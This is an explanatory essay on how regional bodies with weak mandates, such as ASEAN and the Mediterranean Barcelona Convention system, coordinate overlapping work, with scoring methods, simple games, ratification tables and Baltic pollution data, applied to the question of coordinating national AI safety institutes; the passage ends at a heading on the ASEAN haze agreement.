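# How Regional Bodies with Weak Mandates Coordinate, and Whether They Could Coordinate AI Safety

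## What is a weak mandate, and why do the mandates of AI safety bodies overlap?

A regional body is an organisation, network or treaty institution whose members are states in one part of the world. The European Union (EU), the African Union (AU) and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) are among the best known. Smaller ones deal with a shared sea, a river, epidemics or storms. A body's mandate is the set of tasks and powers that its founding text gives it. Founding texts often assign broad tasks but grant only narrow powers. A body has a weak mandate if it cannot bind its members, cannot compel them to hand over information and cannot raise its own money.

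Some of these bodies have now taken up the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), where national institutes, sector regulators and global organisations are already at work. The regional bodies have to coordinate offices they cannot command. How well they can do this depends on which powers they lack and whether those offices have their own reasons to cooperate.

### The parts of authority

A body may hold one kind of authority without the others. ASEAN is a good example because *Measuring International Authority* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2017) examines its founding texts power by power. The coding ends in 2010.

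ASEAN's agreements and protocols generally bind the states that ratify them, but its programmes and projects are mostly non-binding. ASEAN decides by consensus, so every government has a veto. Members contribute equally to the budget, which their foreign ministers approve, also by consensus. The budget therefore cannot exceed the number of members times the amount the least willing member will pay.

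The secretariat opened in 1981 with a secretary-general and seven officials on loan from national ministries. The post of secretary-general now rotates among the member states in alphabetical order for a single five-year term, and the heads of government can dismiss whoever holds it. The secretary-general may draft the budget and propose programmes but cannot adopt either. The secretariat relies for information on a national contact office in each country, called a focal point. A focal point can pass on a question from the secretariat's headquarters in Jakarta, but this does not oblige a ministry to answer.

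The last part is the response to non-compliance. ASEAN's Charter, in force since 2008, refers a serious breach to the Summit, a meeting of heads of state and government that decides by consensus and includes the offending state. An advisory group had proposed a power to temporarily suspend a member's rights, but the political leaders weakened the proposal so much that Hooghe and colleagues do not count what remains as a power to suspend. Trade is the exception, because under a 2004 protocol a state with a complaint gets a panel unless all the governments agree to refuse one, and it may withdraw trade concessions from a state that ignores the ruling. The protocol also provides for an appeal body of seven independent experts, though the governments had appointed none of them at the time of the study.

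The EU differs in nearly every respect. Its executive, the European Commission, drafts the laws, and the Council of Ministers passes many of them by majority, so a government can be bound by a law it voted against. The EU also has the two powers that weak bodies most lack after a decision. According to *(Don't) Fear The Regional Organization* (Alcázar, Jetschke and colleagues, 2025), the Commission monitors whether states comply, and the EU's Court of Justice can impose sanctions on those that do not. *The International Authority Database* (Zürn, Tokhi and Binder, 2021) treats monitoring and enforcement as important for getting states to carry out what they have adopted.

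### Delegation and pooling

Political scientists have tried to measure how much authority states give these bodies. The best-known attempt uses two concepts, delegation and pooling. Delegation is a grant of authority to people who do not take orders from governments, mainly secretariat staff and judges. Pooling is a transfer of authority to a meeting of governments in which a majority can outvote a minority.

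The scoring rules appear in Hooghe, Marks and colleagues (2017), *From Scoring to Aggregation*, a chapter of the same book. Both scores run from 0 to 1 and average over six kinds of decision: admitting members, suspending them, amending the founding text, setting the budget, dealing with members who do not pay, and making policy. For delegation, the coders ask of each kind how far independent people set the agenda, take part in the final decision and settle disputes. For pooling they score the voting rule:

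- a state decides alone: 0
- consensus or unanimity: 0.33
- a qualified majority: 0.66
- a simple majority: 1

They then multiply the result by two weights. The first is for binding force: 1 if the decision is binding, 0.75 if it is conditionally binding, and 0.25 if it is not binding. The second is for ratification: 1 if states do not need to ratify the decision, 0.5 if it binds only the states that ratify it, and 0.25 if all states must ratify it.

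An ASEAN agreement, which requires consensus and binds only the states that ratify it, scores 0.33 × 1 × 0.5, or about 0.17. An ASEAN programme, which requires consensus, is at most conditionally binding and needs no ratification, scores 0.33 × 0.75 × 1, or about 0.25. The programme scores higher despite being less binding because it skips ratification, which returns the decision to each national government.

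*Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014), an earlier version of the exercise, scored 72 bodies on the two scales as they stood in 2010. The EU had the most delegation. ASEAN scored 0.28 on delegation and 0 on pooling, the same scores as NATO and the Gulf Cooperation Council. The zero does not contradict the figures just worked out, because the later book gives some credit for consensus and the article evidently gave none. Scores from the two should therefore not be mixed. The dataset that accompanies *International authority* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2023) has yearly scores for the African Union from 1963 to 2019. The dataset's fourth version corrects a small error in the delegation scores of the second.

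A body can rank high on delegation and low on pooling. The Economic Community of West African States is in the top tenth of the book's sample for delegation, because its secretariat has a near-monopoly on proposing policy and its court hears cases from private individuals. But it is in the bottom third for pooling, because its members have kept a veto over almost all decisions. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, has the reverse pattern. Its members decide by majority vote, and its staff mainly services meetings.

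Hooghe and Marks also found that the more policy fields a body covers, the more its members delegate and the less they pool. They argue that a broad agenda needs staff to prepare it, but it also affects many areas of domestic politics, so governments want to keep their veto. AI affects the work of almost every ministry. If the pattern holds, a general-purpose regional body that takes on AI is more likely to get extra staff than majority voting.

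The measure records only written rules, and a body may not use the powers those rules give it. One observer said the secretariat of South Asia's regional association "hardly exercises even the modest role" its charter assigns. None of the measure's six kinds of decision is devoted to access to information, which is a serious gap for AI safety because so much depends on what developers and ministries will disclose. Alcázar and colleagues also object that adding up the powers of separate organs hides how those organs check one another. These limits do not change the broad ranking of the EU above ASEAN, but small differences in score deserve little weight.

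### What AI safety bodies do

The typical national body in this field is the AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks, usually without regulatory power. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, an early brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), counts five more jurisdictions that followed with institutes or similar bodies. Some names and responsibilities have changed since (the British one is now the AI Security Institute), but the description of their tasks above is still fairly accurate.

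The institutes' central work is evaluation, which means running structured tests of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. A test might check whether the system could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. Evaluation matters most for frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable at a given time. The institutes also research how to test systems and make them safer, help to write standards, and bring governments, companies and scientists together. They or neighbouring agencies also advise ministries and handle incident reporting, which means collecting accounts of failures and misuse so that others can guard against them.

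According to the brief, the British, American and Japanese institutes had a clear remit for the safety of advanced AI but no general responsibility for AI in their countries. Other AI issues were therefore left to other bodies or to no one.

### Where the mandates overlap

The mandates of AI safety bodies overlap first between countries, because a frontier model goes on sale in many countries at once and each national institute has a reason to test it.

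Within each country, the AI body's mandate overlaps with those of sector regulators. A bank that uses a model to decide on loans answers to the financial supervisor, and a hospital that uses one to read scans answers to the health regulator. If criminals use a model to attack either, the cybersecurity agency responds. These agencies all kept their powers when the AI institute opened. IAPS reports that some critics saw the institutes as potentially redundant given existing standards bodies.

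Regional and global bodies add to the overlap. Singapore has an institute-type body, belongs to ASEAN, which has set up its own AI Safety Network, and has taken part in the international network of AI safety institutes. Its officials could receive requests about a single model at the national, regional and global levels.

Political scientists call such an arrangement a regime complex, meaning a set of overlapping institutions that govern one subject with no agreed hierarchy among them. The lack of hierarchy matters because no higher authority can settle disputes between an ASEAN network, a national regulator and a United Nations agency, as a cabinet can between two agencies of one government.

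Some of this overlap is accidental, because governments founded offices at different times for different purposes, but some may be deliberate. Alcázar and colleagues studied 75 regional organisations over seven decades and found that as the organisations' scope widened, their decision-making power grew but was also spread over more organs. This fits the idea that governments add bodies so that no single one becomes too strong. The evidence concerns organs within one organisation, and it doesn't show whether governments treat separate organisations the same way, though the motive would be the same. That question also bears on the debate over whether one central AI body would do better than many.

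Overlap can do three different kinds of damage, and the remedies differ.

Duplication means that two bodies do the same work. For example, two institutes might run the same test on a model to see whether it helps people build biological weapons, and the developer's engineers would have to answer the same questions twice. This wastes money, though the second team sometimes catches the first team's mistake.

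When a task falls in a gap between mandates, nobody does it. Suppose a health regulator covers only products sold as medical devices, and an AI institute tests only frontier models. Neither would cover a small chatbot that gives advice on drug doses but is sold as a "wellness companion". Gaps like this are hard to see because no office is responsible for reporting them.

Two rules conflict if a firm cannot obey both. After an AI incident, a cybersecurity agency might order a company to keep all user logs for a year, while a data-protection authority orders it to delete them after thirty days. A regional secretariat without powers can identify duplication and gaps and suggest who should do what. It can also point out a conflict, but one of the two authorities has to change its rule to resolve it.

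### Two games

Whether a suggestion is enough depends on what each side gains by following it. Two small games, with invented numbers, show the difference.

In the format game, institutes in countries A and B each write up their evaluations in their own format. If both used the same format, each would save the four weeks of staff time a year it now spends translating the other's reports. Adopting the other's format takes one week. The table shows each institute's net gain in weeks, with A's first.

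| | B keeps its own format | B adopts A's format |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its own format** | 0, 0 | 4, 3 |
| **A adopts B's format** | 3, 4 | −1, −1 |

Two cells are stable, those in which one institute keeps its format and the other adopts it. From either cell, an institute that changes course loses at least three weeks. Reaching one of them is difficult because each institute would rather the other switched, and if both switch at once, they merely swap formats. A secretariat without any powers can deal with this by circulating a template and naming a date. Once A expects B to use the template, A's best choice is to use it too, so no one needs to enforce its use. A neutral third format may be the easiest to agree on, because neither institute has to give way to the other. The change takes each institute a week and leaves it with a net gain of three, for a total of six weeks instead of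 seven.

The testing game is harder. Each institute can pay $6 million for a set of tests, A on cyber attacks and B on biological weapons. Both publish what they find, and each set of results is worth $4 million to each country, whoever paid for it. The net gains, in millions, are these:

| | B pays | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays** | 2, 2 | −2, 4 |
| **A waits** | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

If B pays, A gets 2 by paying and 4 by waiting. If B waits, A loses 2 by paying and gets 0 by waiting. A therefore does better by waiting whatever B does, and the same holds for B, so both wait and get 0, although each would get 2 if both paid. A template and a date do not help, because an institute gains by waiting even when it fully expects the other to pay.

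A strong body could make paying the better choice for an institute by charging it more than $2 million if it waits, or by giving it a subsidy of the same size if it pays. A body with a weak mandate has neither the binding authority to impose the charge nor the money to fund the subsidy.

Institutes may still pay for tests without the threat of a fine, though less dependably. If the tests recur every year, each institute can threaten to stop for good once the other skips its turn. Skipping then brings $4 million once and nothing afterwards, while paying brings $2 million every year, so paying is better as long as an institute values a gain next year at more than half the same gain today. The threat works only if each institute can see whether the other ran its tests. A secretariat can help by publishing who did what, provided the members tell it. A rich country may also pay unprompted if a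 test is worth more than $6 million to it alone, and its neighbours will then benefit without paying.

The institutes could also stop publishing results and share them only with those that paid. An institute that waited would then get 0 whatever the other did, and both would pay once each was confident that the other would. This would make the testing game much more like the format game, where the outcome depends on expectations that a secretariat can influence. But a country that stayed out would not see the test results for a model that its banks and hospitals might already be using.

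## How does a framework convention with a secretariat and an action plan work?

Countries around a shared sea have faced both kinds of problem for decades. Their laboratories need to measure pollution in the same way, which is a matter of agreeing on a format. They also need one another to pay for sewage works that partly benefit the neighbours, and each country gains by waiting for the others to pay. Since the 1970s many of them have used the same structure. Its legal core is a framework convention, a treaty that sets aims, general duties and institutions, and leaves detailed duties to later instruments. An action plan, which is usually not legally binding, sets out activities with tasks, dates and budgets. A secretariat of permanent staff supports both by preparing meetings, gathering reports and running programmes. The Council of Europe's AI convention is also a framework convention.

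The oldest regional-seas example is in the Mediterranean. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) launched its Regional Seas Programme in 1974. More than 143 countries have since joined 18 conventions and action plans, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–5 December 2025* (2025) on the latest meeting of the Mediterranean governments.

### A plan first, then a treaty

Mediterranean governments and the European Commission approved the Mediterranean Action Plan in 1975. It initially aimed to help governments assess and control pollution and write their own marine policies. Because an action plan needs no ratification, work could begin without waiting for parliaments. The plan also endorsed drafting a framework convention and two protocols. A protocol is a separate treaty under the convention that adds specific duties for the states that join it.

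The governments adopted the Barcelona Convention in February 1976, and it took effect two years later. In 1995 they amended it to cover the coast and renamed it the *Convention for the Protection of the Marine Environment and the Coastal Region*. They also broadened the responsibility that parties accept in the preamble, from "preserve this common heritage" in the *1976 Convention for the Protection of the Mediterranean Sea Against Pollution* to "preserve and sustainably develop" it. All 21 coastal countries and the EU are parties, including Israel and Syria, which are hostile to each other.

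Under Article 4, the parties' main duty is to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent and reduce pollution and, "to the fullest possible extent", to end it. The article sets no figures or deadlines, and each government decides in the first instance what is appropriate. The other clauses are about as loose. Parties apply the precautionary principle "in accordance with their capabilities", include time limits in their programmes "where appropriate", and "shall endeavour" to set up a monitoring system.

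The procedural duties are much firmer. A party that learns of a pollution emergency must notify the secretariat "without delay" and warn any party likely to suffer from it. Each party must also pass laws to carry out the Convention and report on what it has done. It is therefore much easier to show that a government has breached the Convention by failing to notify or report than by polluting.

The Convention gives the system a permanence that the plan alone could not. It requires the governments to meet every two years in a conference of the parties, where a treaty's member states make decisions. Its binding text also includes a pledge to implement the non-binding Action Plan. The plan supplies the practical work. For 2024 and 2025 it consisted of 104 main activities, according to UNEP/MAP's *Programme of Work and Budget for 2024-2025*, the decision in which the parties approved them.

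### Protocols and uneven coverage

Under Article 29, a state cannot join the Convention, which is the general treaty, unless it also joins at least one of the specific treaties, called protocols. It also cannot join a protocol without joining the Convention. Each protocol binds only its own parties, and only they make decisions about it. The first two protocols took effect on the same day as the Convention, so the Convention was never in force without a protocol.

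The Convention now has seven protocols. UNEP publishes ratification tables for the Convention and for the protocols on dumping, land-based pollution, offshore drilling, hazardous wastes and coastal zones. *Conventions & Protocols*, a page kept by REMPEC, the system's centre for pollution from ships, gives the figures for the protocol on emergencies. The counts below come from copies of these tables, the most recent from June 2026. The table omits the seventh protocol, which covers protected areas and biodiversity.

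| Protocol | Adopted | In force | Parties (of 22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dumping from ships and aircraft | 1976 | 1978 | 21 |
| Oil spills and other emergencies | 1976 | 1978 | 22 |
| Prevention and emergencies (replaces the one above) | 2002 | 2004 | 17 |
| Pollution from land, original text | 1980 | 1983 | 22 |
| Pollution from land, amended text | 1996 | 2008 | 17 |
| Offshore drilling | 1994 | 2011 | 8 |
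| Hazardous wastes | 1996 | 2008 | 7 |
| Coastal zones | 2008 | 2011 | 13 |

Nearly everyone accepted the early protocols, but the later ones have drawn fewer parties. The offshore protocol took 17 years to come into force, and Egypt and Israel, which have large offshore gas fields, are not parties to it. At their meeting in Cairo in December 2025, the parties again urged governments to ratify it. The EU has joined, but France, Greece, Italy, Malta, Slovenia and Spain have not joined individually.

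Only Albania, Morocco and Syria belong to all three protocols on drilling, wastes and coasts. Algeria, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Egypt, Greece and Monaco belong to none, although Greece hosts the secretariat. Ratifying many protocols does not prove effort, since Syria has one of the longest lists of ratifications and has been in civil war for much of the time since 2011.

Some of the unevenness comes from the rules for amendment. An amendment to a protocol takes effect only after three-fourths of the protocol's parties have accepted it, and then only for those that did. The 1996 amendments on land-based pollution took 12 years to reach that threshold. The 1995 amendments on dumping still had no date of entry into force in UNEP's copy of January 2025. By then 15 of the 21 parties had accepted them, one short of three-fourths, most recently Syria in April 2008.

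The parties can change annexes, which list substances or species, much more quickly. An amendment to an annex needs a three-fourths vote and then binds every party that does not object within a set period. New annexes to the land-based protocol, adopted in December 2021, took effect 13 months later. A government can stay out of an ordinary amendment by doing nothing, but it has to act to stay out of a change to an annex. Tunisia and Libya, for example, have entered reservations on certain sharks in the lists of protected species. When technical details change faster than parliaments ratify, deciding what goes into an annex may matter more than how the main articles are worded.

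### Why states sign the general text first

A government that signs a general text knows roughly that it must attend meetings, write reports and contribute a small amount to the budget. It usually does not know what a specific duty will cost. In 1976, for example, a ministry could not easily have estimated the cost of cleaning up every sewage outfall on its coast, because nobody had surveyed the outfalls. Monitoring under the action plan reduces that uncertainty, and by the time a protocol is ready to sign, the government has officials who know the subject.

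Members also get benefits without having to accept more duties. A party votes on the budget and the action plan, can ask the secretariat for help drafting its laws, and can host a regional centre. The convention's general wording also suits rivals, because two governments that do not recognise each other can both promise to protect the sea without promising anything directly to each other.

The objection to this sequence is that the second step may never come, because ministers can point to the convention as evidence of action and the pressure for costly duties then fades. Slow ratification lends the objection some support. Italy signed the coastal protocol in January 2008 and ratified it in January 2026, according to PAP/RAC's *Italy ratifies ICZM Protocol, becoming the 13th Party under the Barcelona Convention* (2026). On land-based pollution, Lebanon ratified 14 years after signing.

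The governments could instead have put drilling, wastes and coasts into a single treaty that states had to accept or refuse as a whole. The present record suggests that such a treaty would have three parties, though that is probably too low because some states would accept a chapter they disliked to get the others. Negotiators would also have weakened the hardest chapters to win ratifications. The separate protocols have 8, 7 and 13 parties, and even the states outside all three still attend the meetings and owe reports under the Convention. The opt-in structure looks better than a single treaty where partial coverage is worth having, but worse where one large state outside can undo what the others achieve.

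### Staff, centres and money

UNEP serves as the Convention's secretariat under Article 17, through a coordinating unit in Athens. The unit convenes meetings, passes on notifications, answers enquiries, reports on implementation and keeps in touch with other international bodies. It may help a government draft environmental laws, but only if asked. The article does not allow it to inspect factories, demand documents or rule that a party is in breach. Its staff work for the United Nations, so no single Mediterranean government can give them orders, but the parties approve the unit's staffing with the budget. For 2024 and 2025, they accepted higher staff costs on condition that the money came from unspent balances.

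Regional activity centres do much of the technical work, each handling one subject and based in a different country. REMPEC, in Malta, deals with pollution from ships and is run by the International Maritime Organization. Others work on protected areas from Tunis, on coastal planning from Split and on information from Rome. Daily Sabah (2025) reported that a centre on climate change was due to open in Istanbul in 2026, after the Cairo meeting approved its mandate. Israel had expressed reservations about the centre's budget and the way it was set up, but withdrew them.

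The centres bring expertise that the Athens unit lacks, and they give host governments a reason to spend money on the system. Tunisia, for example, told the Cairo meeting that it contributes to the budget of the centre it hosts. But the parties lose some common control. In a 2023 UNEP/MAP decision on governance, they asked host governments to "rigorously implement" the shared operating principles and to follow agreed recommendations on recruitment, which suggests that some hosts were not already doing so.

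A protocol can also exist without permanent staff to run it. The parties decided in 2019 not to appoint a programme officer for offshore drilling at REMPEC, and the centre has relied on consultants since. In Cairo, Israel called for a permanent officer and the EU wanted core funding for the work. An association of oil and gas producers backed in-kind contributions for training, which would fill a gap but come from the industry that the protocol is meant to restrain.

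The budget has a small, fairly dependable core and a larger part that depends on donors. The secretariat's draft for 2026 and 2027 came to €37.6 million, down from €45.5 million for the previous two years. About €15.8 million of it appears to be core money, with 67% going to posts and other administrative costs, 10% to programme support and 23%, or about €3.6 million over two years, to activities across the whole Mediterranean. The rest comes from outside funders, which in the previous budget included the EU, the Global Environment Facility and the French and Italian governments. When the parties approved that budget, more than €10 million of the outside money was not yet secured. Donors usually pay for particular projects, so they strongly influence which parts of the plan go ahead.

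The Mediterranean Trust Fund is at the centre of the core budget, and every party owes it a yearly contribution. The shares follow the scale the United Nations uses for its own budget. UNEP's statement of contributions lists a total of €5,706,786 for 2026. France owes €1,985,237 of this, Italy €1,447,504 and Spain €975,123, together 77%. Montenegro owes €2,058. If the parties paid equal shares, as ASEAN's members do, and Montenegro refused to pay more than €2,058, the fund would receive about €45,000 a year. The EU adds a voluntary €596,484 to its ordinary share of €142,670, and Greece owes a further $400,000 as host.

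The Convention itself sets no penalty for a party that does not pay, yet the fund collected over 97% of contributions in every year from 2020 to 2025. States will evidently pay modest, agreed shares without the threat of a fine, which is more cooperation than the testing game in the last section would predict. Part of the reason may be that the three largest payers have long coasts and would want much of the work done anyway. Depending on them is risky, however. At the end of March 2026 the fund had received only 46% of the year's money, mainly because France had not yet paid. Parties also owed €1.26 million in old debts, more than half of it from Libya, which did not attend the Cairo meeting. At that meeting the parties agreed not to raise contributions for 2026 and 2027.

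### One duty from treaty to report

The rules on pollution from land show how the parts work together. Under Article 8 of the amended Convention, the parties must take "all appropriate measures" against pollution that reaches the sea through outfalls, rivers, run-off or the air. They must also draw up plans to phase out toxic substances that persist and build up in living things. The article leaves open which substances to phase out first and by what date.

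The protocol on land-based pollution makes the duty more specific. Under its amended text, governments must have a system for authorising discharges, and the parties can vote by a two-thirds majority to adopt regional plans with measures and timetables. A plan then binds each party to the amended text unless it objects within about six months. This departs only mildly from consensus, since a government that loses the vote can still opt out. But Algeria, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Egypt, Lebanon and Libya have accepted only the 1980 text, so this procedure does not apply to them. Egypt's absence is a large gap because the Nile enters the sea there.

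In December 2021 the parties used this procedure to adopt regional plans on urban wastewater and sewage sludge. The next step is national action plans. At Cairo the parties endorsed a set of these for 2026 to 2035, each with its own measures and timetable. They "urged" governments to carry out the plans and invited them to provide money and institutional support "on a voluntary basis". They also adopted a strategy there under which the parties are to implement the binding measures on wastewater and litter by 2030. When Egypt raised concerns about this target, the secretariat replied that it was not binding.

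A regional plan reaches a national ministry through a focal point, who in this system is an official who can speak for the government. According to UNEP's *Contracting Parties* page, the focal points review progress and see that the parties' recommendations are carried out in their own countries. They also settle much of the text before the ministers arrive, and in September 2025 they spent four days in Athens preparing for the Cairo meeting. Without them, nobody in a ministry would be responsible for replying to the secretariat. However, a focal point in an environment ministry cannot order a finance ministry to build a treatment plant.

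The last step is the national report. Every party must report on the measures it has taken, how well they worked and what problems it met. Reports for 2024 and 2025 are due by December 2026. In Cairo the parties were still adopting sections of the reporting form for the land-based protocol. Because few reports were coming in, they also allowed governments that had fallen behind to submit one combined report for several periods. That may bring in some missing reports, but it will make it harder to tell what happened in which year.

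A Compliance Committee, set up in 2008, works to "facilitate and promote" compliance when governments fall short of their obligations. Under Article 27, the parties may assess a state's record and recommend steps, but they cannot fine or suspend it. Disputes between parties can go to binding arbitration, but only if both sides agree, either at the time or by a declaration in advance. The committee is useful to a government that wants to comply but lacks the staff or expertise. It can do little about a government that has decided not to build a treatment plant, and it is at a disadvantage when a government has not submitted its report.

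### Two variants

In the Carpathian mountains, the treaty came first. Seven states (Czechia, Hungary, Poland, Romania, Serbia, Slovakia and Ukraine) signed a framework convention in Kyiv in 2003, and it took effect in 2006. It covers subjects including farming, forests, water, transport, tourism and cultural heritage, and UNEP runs the secretariat from Vienna. The parties adopted the first protocol, on biodiversity, in 2008, but it took effect only in 2010, so for about four years they had only general duties. The Mediterranean rule that each party must join at least one protocol would have prevented this. Starting with a general convention lets the parties take up almost any subject without amending it, and gives several ministries a stake from the beginning. Five of the seven states are also EU members, so EU law already gives them many of the specific duties that the convention leaves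 out. The drawback is that practical work has less support than in the Mediterranean, because the Carpathian system has no similar network of regional centres and no group of rich members to fund most of the budget.

The East Asian Seas programme has an action plan but no treaty. Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand adopted the plan in 1981, and Cambodia, China, South Korea and Vietnam joined later. Their governments meet in a coordinating body, COBSEA, with a UNEP secretariat in Bangkok. Because there is nothing to ratify, they can revise the plan whenever they meet. They can also work together without first defining the waters a treaty would cover, which would be awkward in the South China Sea, where several of them have rival claims. However, no regional treaty obliges members to report or lets them turn general aims into binding protocols. An environment ministry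 seeking money for the programme also cannot tell its finance ministry that the country has a legal duty under a regional convention. The programme relies on goodwill and on the global treaties its members have joined separately.

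## Have such conventions changed what states do?

Mediterranean governments have met, paid their shares and ratified protocols for fifty years. Their participation is easy to count, but finding out whether the treaties have made the sea cleaner requires comparing the Mediterranean with a sea that never had them.

### Measuring what a treaty achieved

Compliance is a poor measure of a convention's effect. A government can honour a duty to take "all appropriate measures" without changing anything, and governments often sign what they already meant to do. Pollution levels are not much better, because they also depend on factory closures, new technology, other laws and the weather. About 879,000 tonnes of nitrogen entered the Baltic Sea in 2023, but in a year of normal weather it would have been about 840,000, according to HELCOM's *Inputs of nutrients*. The nine Baltic coastal states and the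 EU run their convention on the sea through HELCOM, the Helsinki Commission.

Helm and Sprinz (2000), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, proposed a score for a regime's effectiveness that takes other causes into account. In this literature, a regime is a treaty together with the rules and institutions around it. The score compares the actual result with what states would have done without the treaty (the no-regime counterfactual) and with the best result for all the states taken together (the collective optimum).

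Score = (actual result − result without the regime) ÷ (best collective result − result without the regime)

A score of 0 means the regime changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it achieved everything the states could have gained by acting together. Helm and Sprinz applied the score to two treaties on cross-border air pollution in Europe. Both treaties had positive effects but scored well below 1.

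Researchers can't observe either hypothetical result, so they have to estimate both. In *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness*, Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal describe how Helm and Sprinz estimated the optimum. They added the cost of cutting emissions to the cost of the damage, which they inferred, and looked for the lowest total.

The phosphorus that reaches the Baltic makes a convenient example. Phosphorus and nitrogen, largely from farms and sewage, feed algae and leave the deep water short of oxygen. HELCOM's members have agreed on ceilings for both. For the sea as a whole, the phosphorus ceiling means a cut of about 40% from the average of 1997–2003, according to Stockholm University's *Understanding how eutrophication is quantified in the HELCOM BSAP*. The measured cut by 2023 was 33%. If the 40% cut stands in for the best collective result, the score depends on what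 would have happened to the load without HELCOM:

| Assumed change without the regime | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Load rises by 10% | (33 + 10) ÷ (40 + 10) | 0.86 |
| No change | 33 ÷ 40 | 0.83 |
| Load falls by 20% | (33 − 20) ÷ (40 − 20) | 0.65 |
| Load falls by 30% | (33 − 30) ÷ (40 − 30) | 0.30 |
| Load falls by 33% | (33 − 33) ÷ (40 − 33) | 0 |

The same measured cut can therefore suggest a very successful regime or a useless one. The score is least stable when the counterfactual is close to the target, because the denominator is then small. Raising the assumed fall from 0 to 20% lowers the score by 0.18, but raising it by another 10 points lowers it by 0.35. Most Baltic states would have had to clean up their sewage under EU law anyway, so the lower rows of the table are quite plausible.

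The stand-in for the optimum is also questionable. Researchers set the Baltic ceilings by looking for the highest loads at which the sea could still recover, without weighing the cost of the cuts. If the true optimum were a 50% cut, the score in the second row would be 0.66 instead of 0.83. These scores illustrate the method and should not be taken as estimates of what HELCOM achieved.

### The Baltic: targets against measured loads

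HELCOM's members agreed on provisional nutrient targets in 2007, revised them in 2013 with better models and confirmed them in 2021. There is a ceiling for nitrogen and another for phosphorus in each of seven sub-basins. By 2023 loads were below both ceilings in four of the seven, which sounds like a respectable result. But where the scientists saw no need for a cut, they set the ceiling at the average load of 1997–2003, so those targets only required countries not to make things worse. Six targets required a real cut:

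| Target | Change from 1997–2003 to 2023 | Ceiling met? |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen, Kattegat | down 26–28% | Yes |
| Nitrogen, Baltic Proper | down 9–11% | No |
| Nitrogen, Gulf of Finland | no significant change | No |
| Phosphorus, Baltic Proper | down 35% | No |
| Phosphorus, Gulf of Finland | down 48% | No |
| Phosphorus, Gulf of Riga | down 33% | Too uncertain to tell |

(The ranges appear because HELCOM gives slightly different figures in different places.)

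Only one of the six targets has clearly been met. The reductions in phosphorus are still large, and it matters where they came from.

The total nitrogen entering the Baltic Sea fell by 11%, and HELCOM attributes 87% of the fall to lower deposition from the atmosphere. The nitrogen arriving by river and pipe did not change significantly for the sea as a whole, and it rose in the Baltic Proper and the Gulf of Riga. HELCOM deserves little credit for the limits on nitrogen emissions to the air, which come from an EU directive and the Gothenburg Protocol, an agreement under the UN Economic Commission for Europe.

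The fall in phosphorus is better evidence that the regional body made a difference. HELCOM's *Reducing nutrient inputs to the Baltic Sea* (2025) reports that phosphorus from towns that discharge directly into the sea fell by 1,130 tonnes, or 56%, by 2021. Russia accounted for 593 tonnes, mainly because St Petersburg improved its sewage treatment. EU law does not apply there, so it cannot explain the largest single improvement. The standards HELCOM had recommended for municipal wastewater may have helped, but the load figures cannot separate their influence from the city's own reasons for building better plants.

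Only Denmark is on course to meet its share for both nutrients by 2030, the deadline in the current action plan. Existing and planned measures should remove another 78,000 tonnes of nitrogen a year, but countries would still be nearly 77,000 tonnes short. The measures should also cut phosphorus by 3,150 tonnes, which would leave a gap of about 3,650. In the Baltic Proper, Poland would still be 2,416 tonnes over its phosphorus limit, and Lithuania 26,682 tonnes over its nitrogen limit. HELCOM has no information on Russia's position.

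Farming is the main obstacle. It supplied about 45% of the nitrogen and 30% of the phosphorus in 2021, and its share has grown as towns have cut theirs. A ministry can pay for a treatment plant and measure its discharge, but to reduce run-off it has to change what a great many farmers do with manure and fertiliser, and it can't easily measure the result on any one field. Only four countries told HELCOM how much they expected each of their measures to achieve.

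Model simulations suggest that even if the countries met every ceiling, the sea could take half a century or more to recover fully, with significant improvement after one or two decades. A government that pays for cuts now will probably be out of office before voters see clearer water, but it can point to published loads in the meantime. Countries can also use these loads to see whether their neighbours are doing their part, and being able to see this was the condition for cooperation without fines in the repeated testing game.

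### The Mediterranean: changed policies, uncertain pollution

The best-known argument that a regime with weak powers can change governments from within is *Do regimes matter?* (Haas, 1989), a single case study of the Mediterranean Action Plan. Haas credited the plan's influence to scientists, whom he called an epistemic community, meaning a network of experts who share an understanding of a problem and of what to do about it. In his account, the plan empowered these experts, who formed a coalition across borders and steered their own governments towards new objectives, and national policies then became more alike.

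This matters for any body that cannot give orders, because the pressure on a government comes from its own advisers. The secretariat only has to bring the experts together and give them work that ministers need, which takes little money and no majority voting.

Critics have objected to what such studies count as success. *Contributions to International Environmental Negotiation in the Mediterranean Context* (Kütting) argues that most regime scholars look at how well states cooperate and treat the regime's effect on the underlying problem as secondary. By that standard, scholars could call a regime effective even if the sea it covers kept deteriorating. *Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Frantzi, 2007) similarly argues that researchers had paid more attention to how such agreements arise than to what happens once they are in force.

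Frantzi also questioned whether the cooperation itself had lasted. In *What determines the institutional performance of environmental regimes?* she found that the Mediterranean regime was successful when governments created it but later performed inadequately. In *Is science the driving force in the operation of environmental regimes?* she and Lovett tested whether the theory of epistemic communities, which had been used to explain how the plan came about, could also explain how it ran.

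Haas and his critics may both be right, because they looked at different periods and different outcomes. Haas wrote in the plan's second decade, when nearly every government had accepted the early protocols. Since then, the protocols on drilling and wastes have gained few parties and many national reports have been late, which fits Frantzi's less favourable verdict. Haas's claim is also about policies, and a ministry can adopt a new sewage policy years before anyone builds a treatment plant.

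The EU makes the regime's effect still harder to isolate. Eight of the 21 coastal states are EU members, and EU law requires them to treat their wastewater. Balsiger, Cugusi and VanDeveer, in *Still saving the Mediterranean*, add that the environment has been a priority of EU policy towards its Mediterranean neighbours since the 1990s, so EU influence extends beyond its members. Comparing the northern and southern shores would not settle the matter, because the northern countries are also richer. There is reasonable evidence that the Mediterranean regime changed how governments made policy, at least in its early years, but much less that it reduced pollution below what it would have been otherwise.

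### The ASEAN haze agreement: good monitoring, continuing fires

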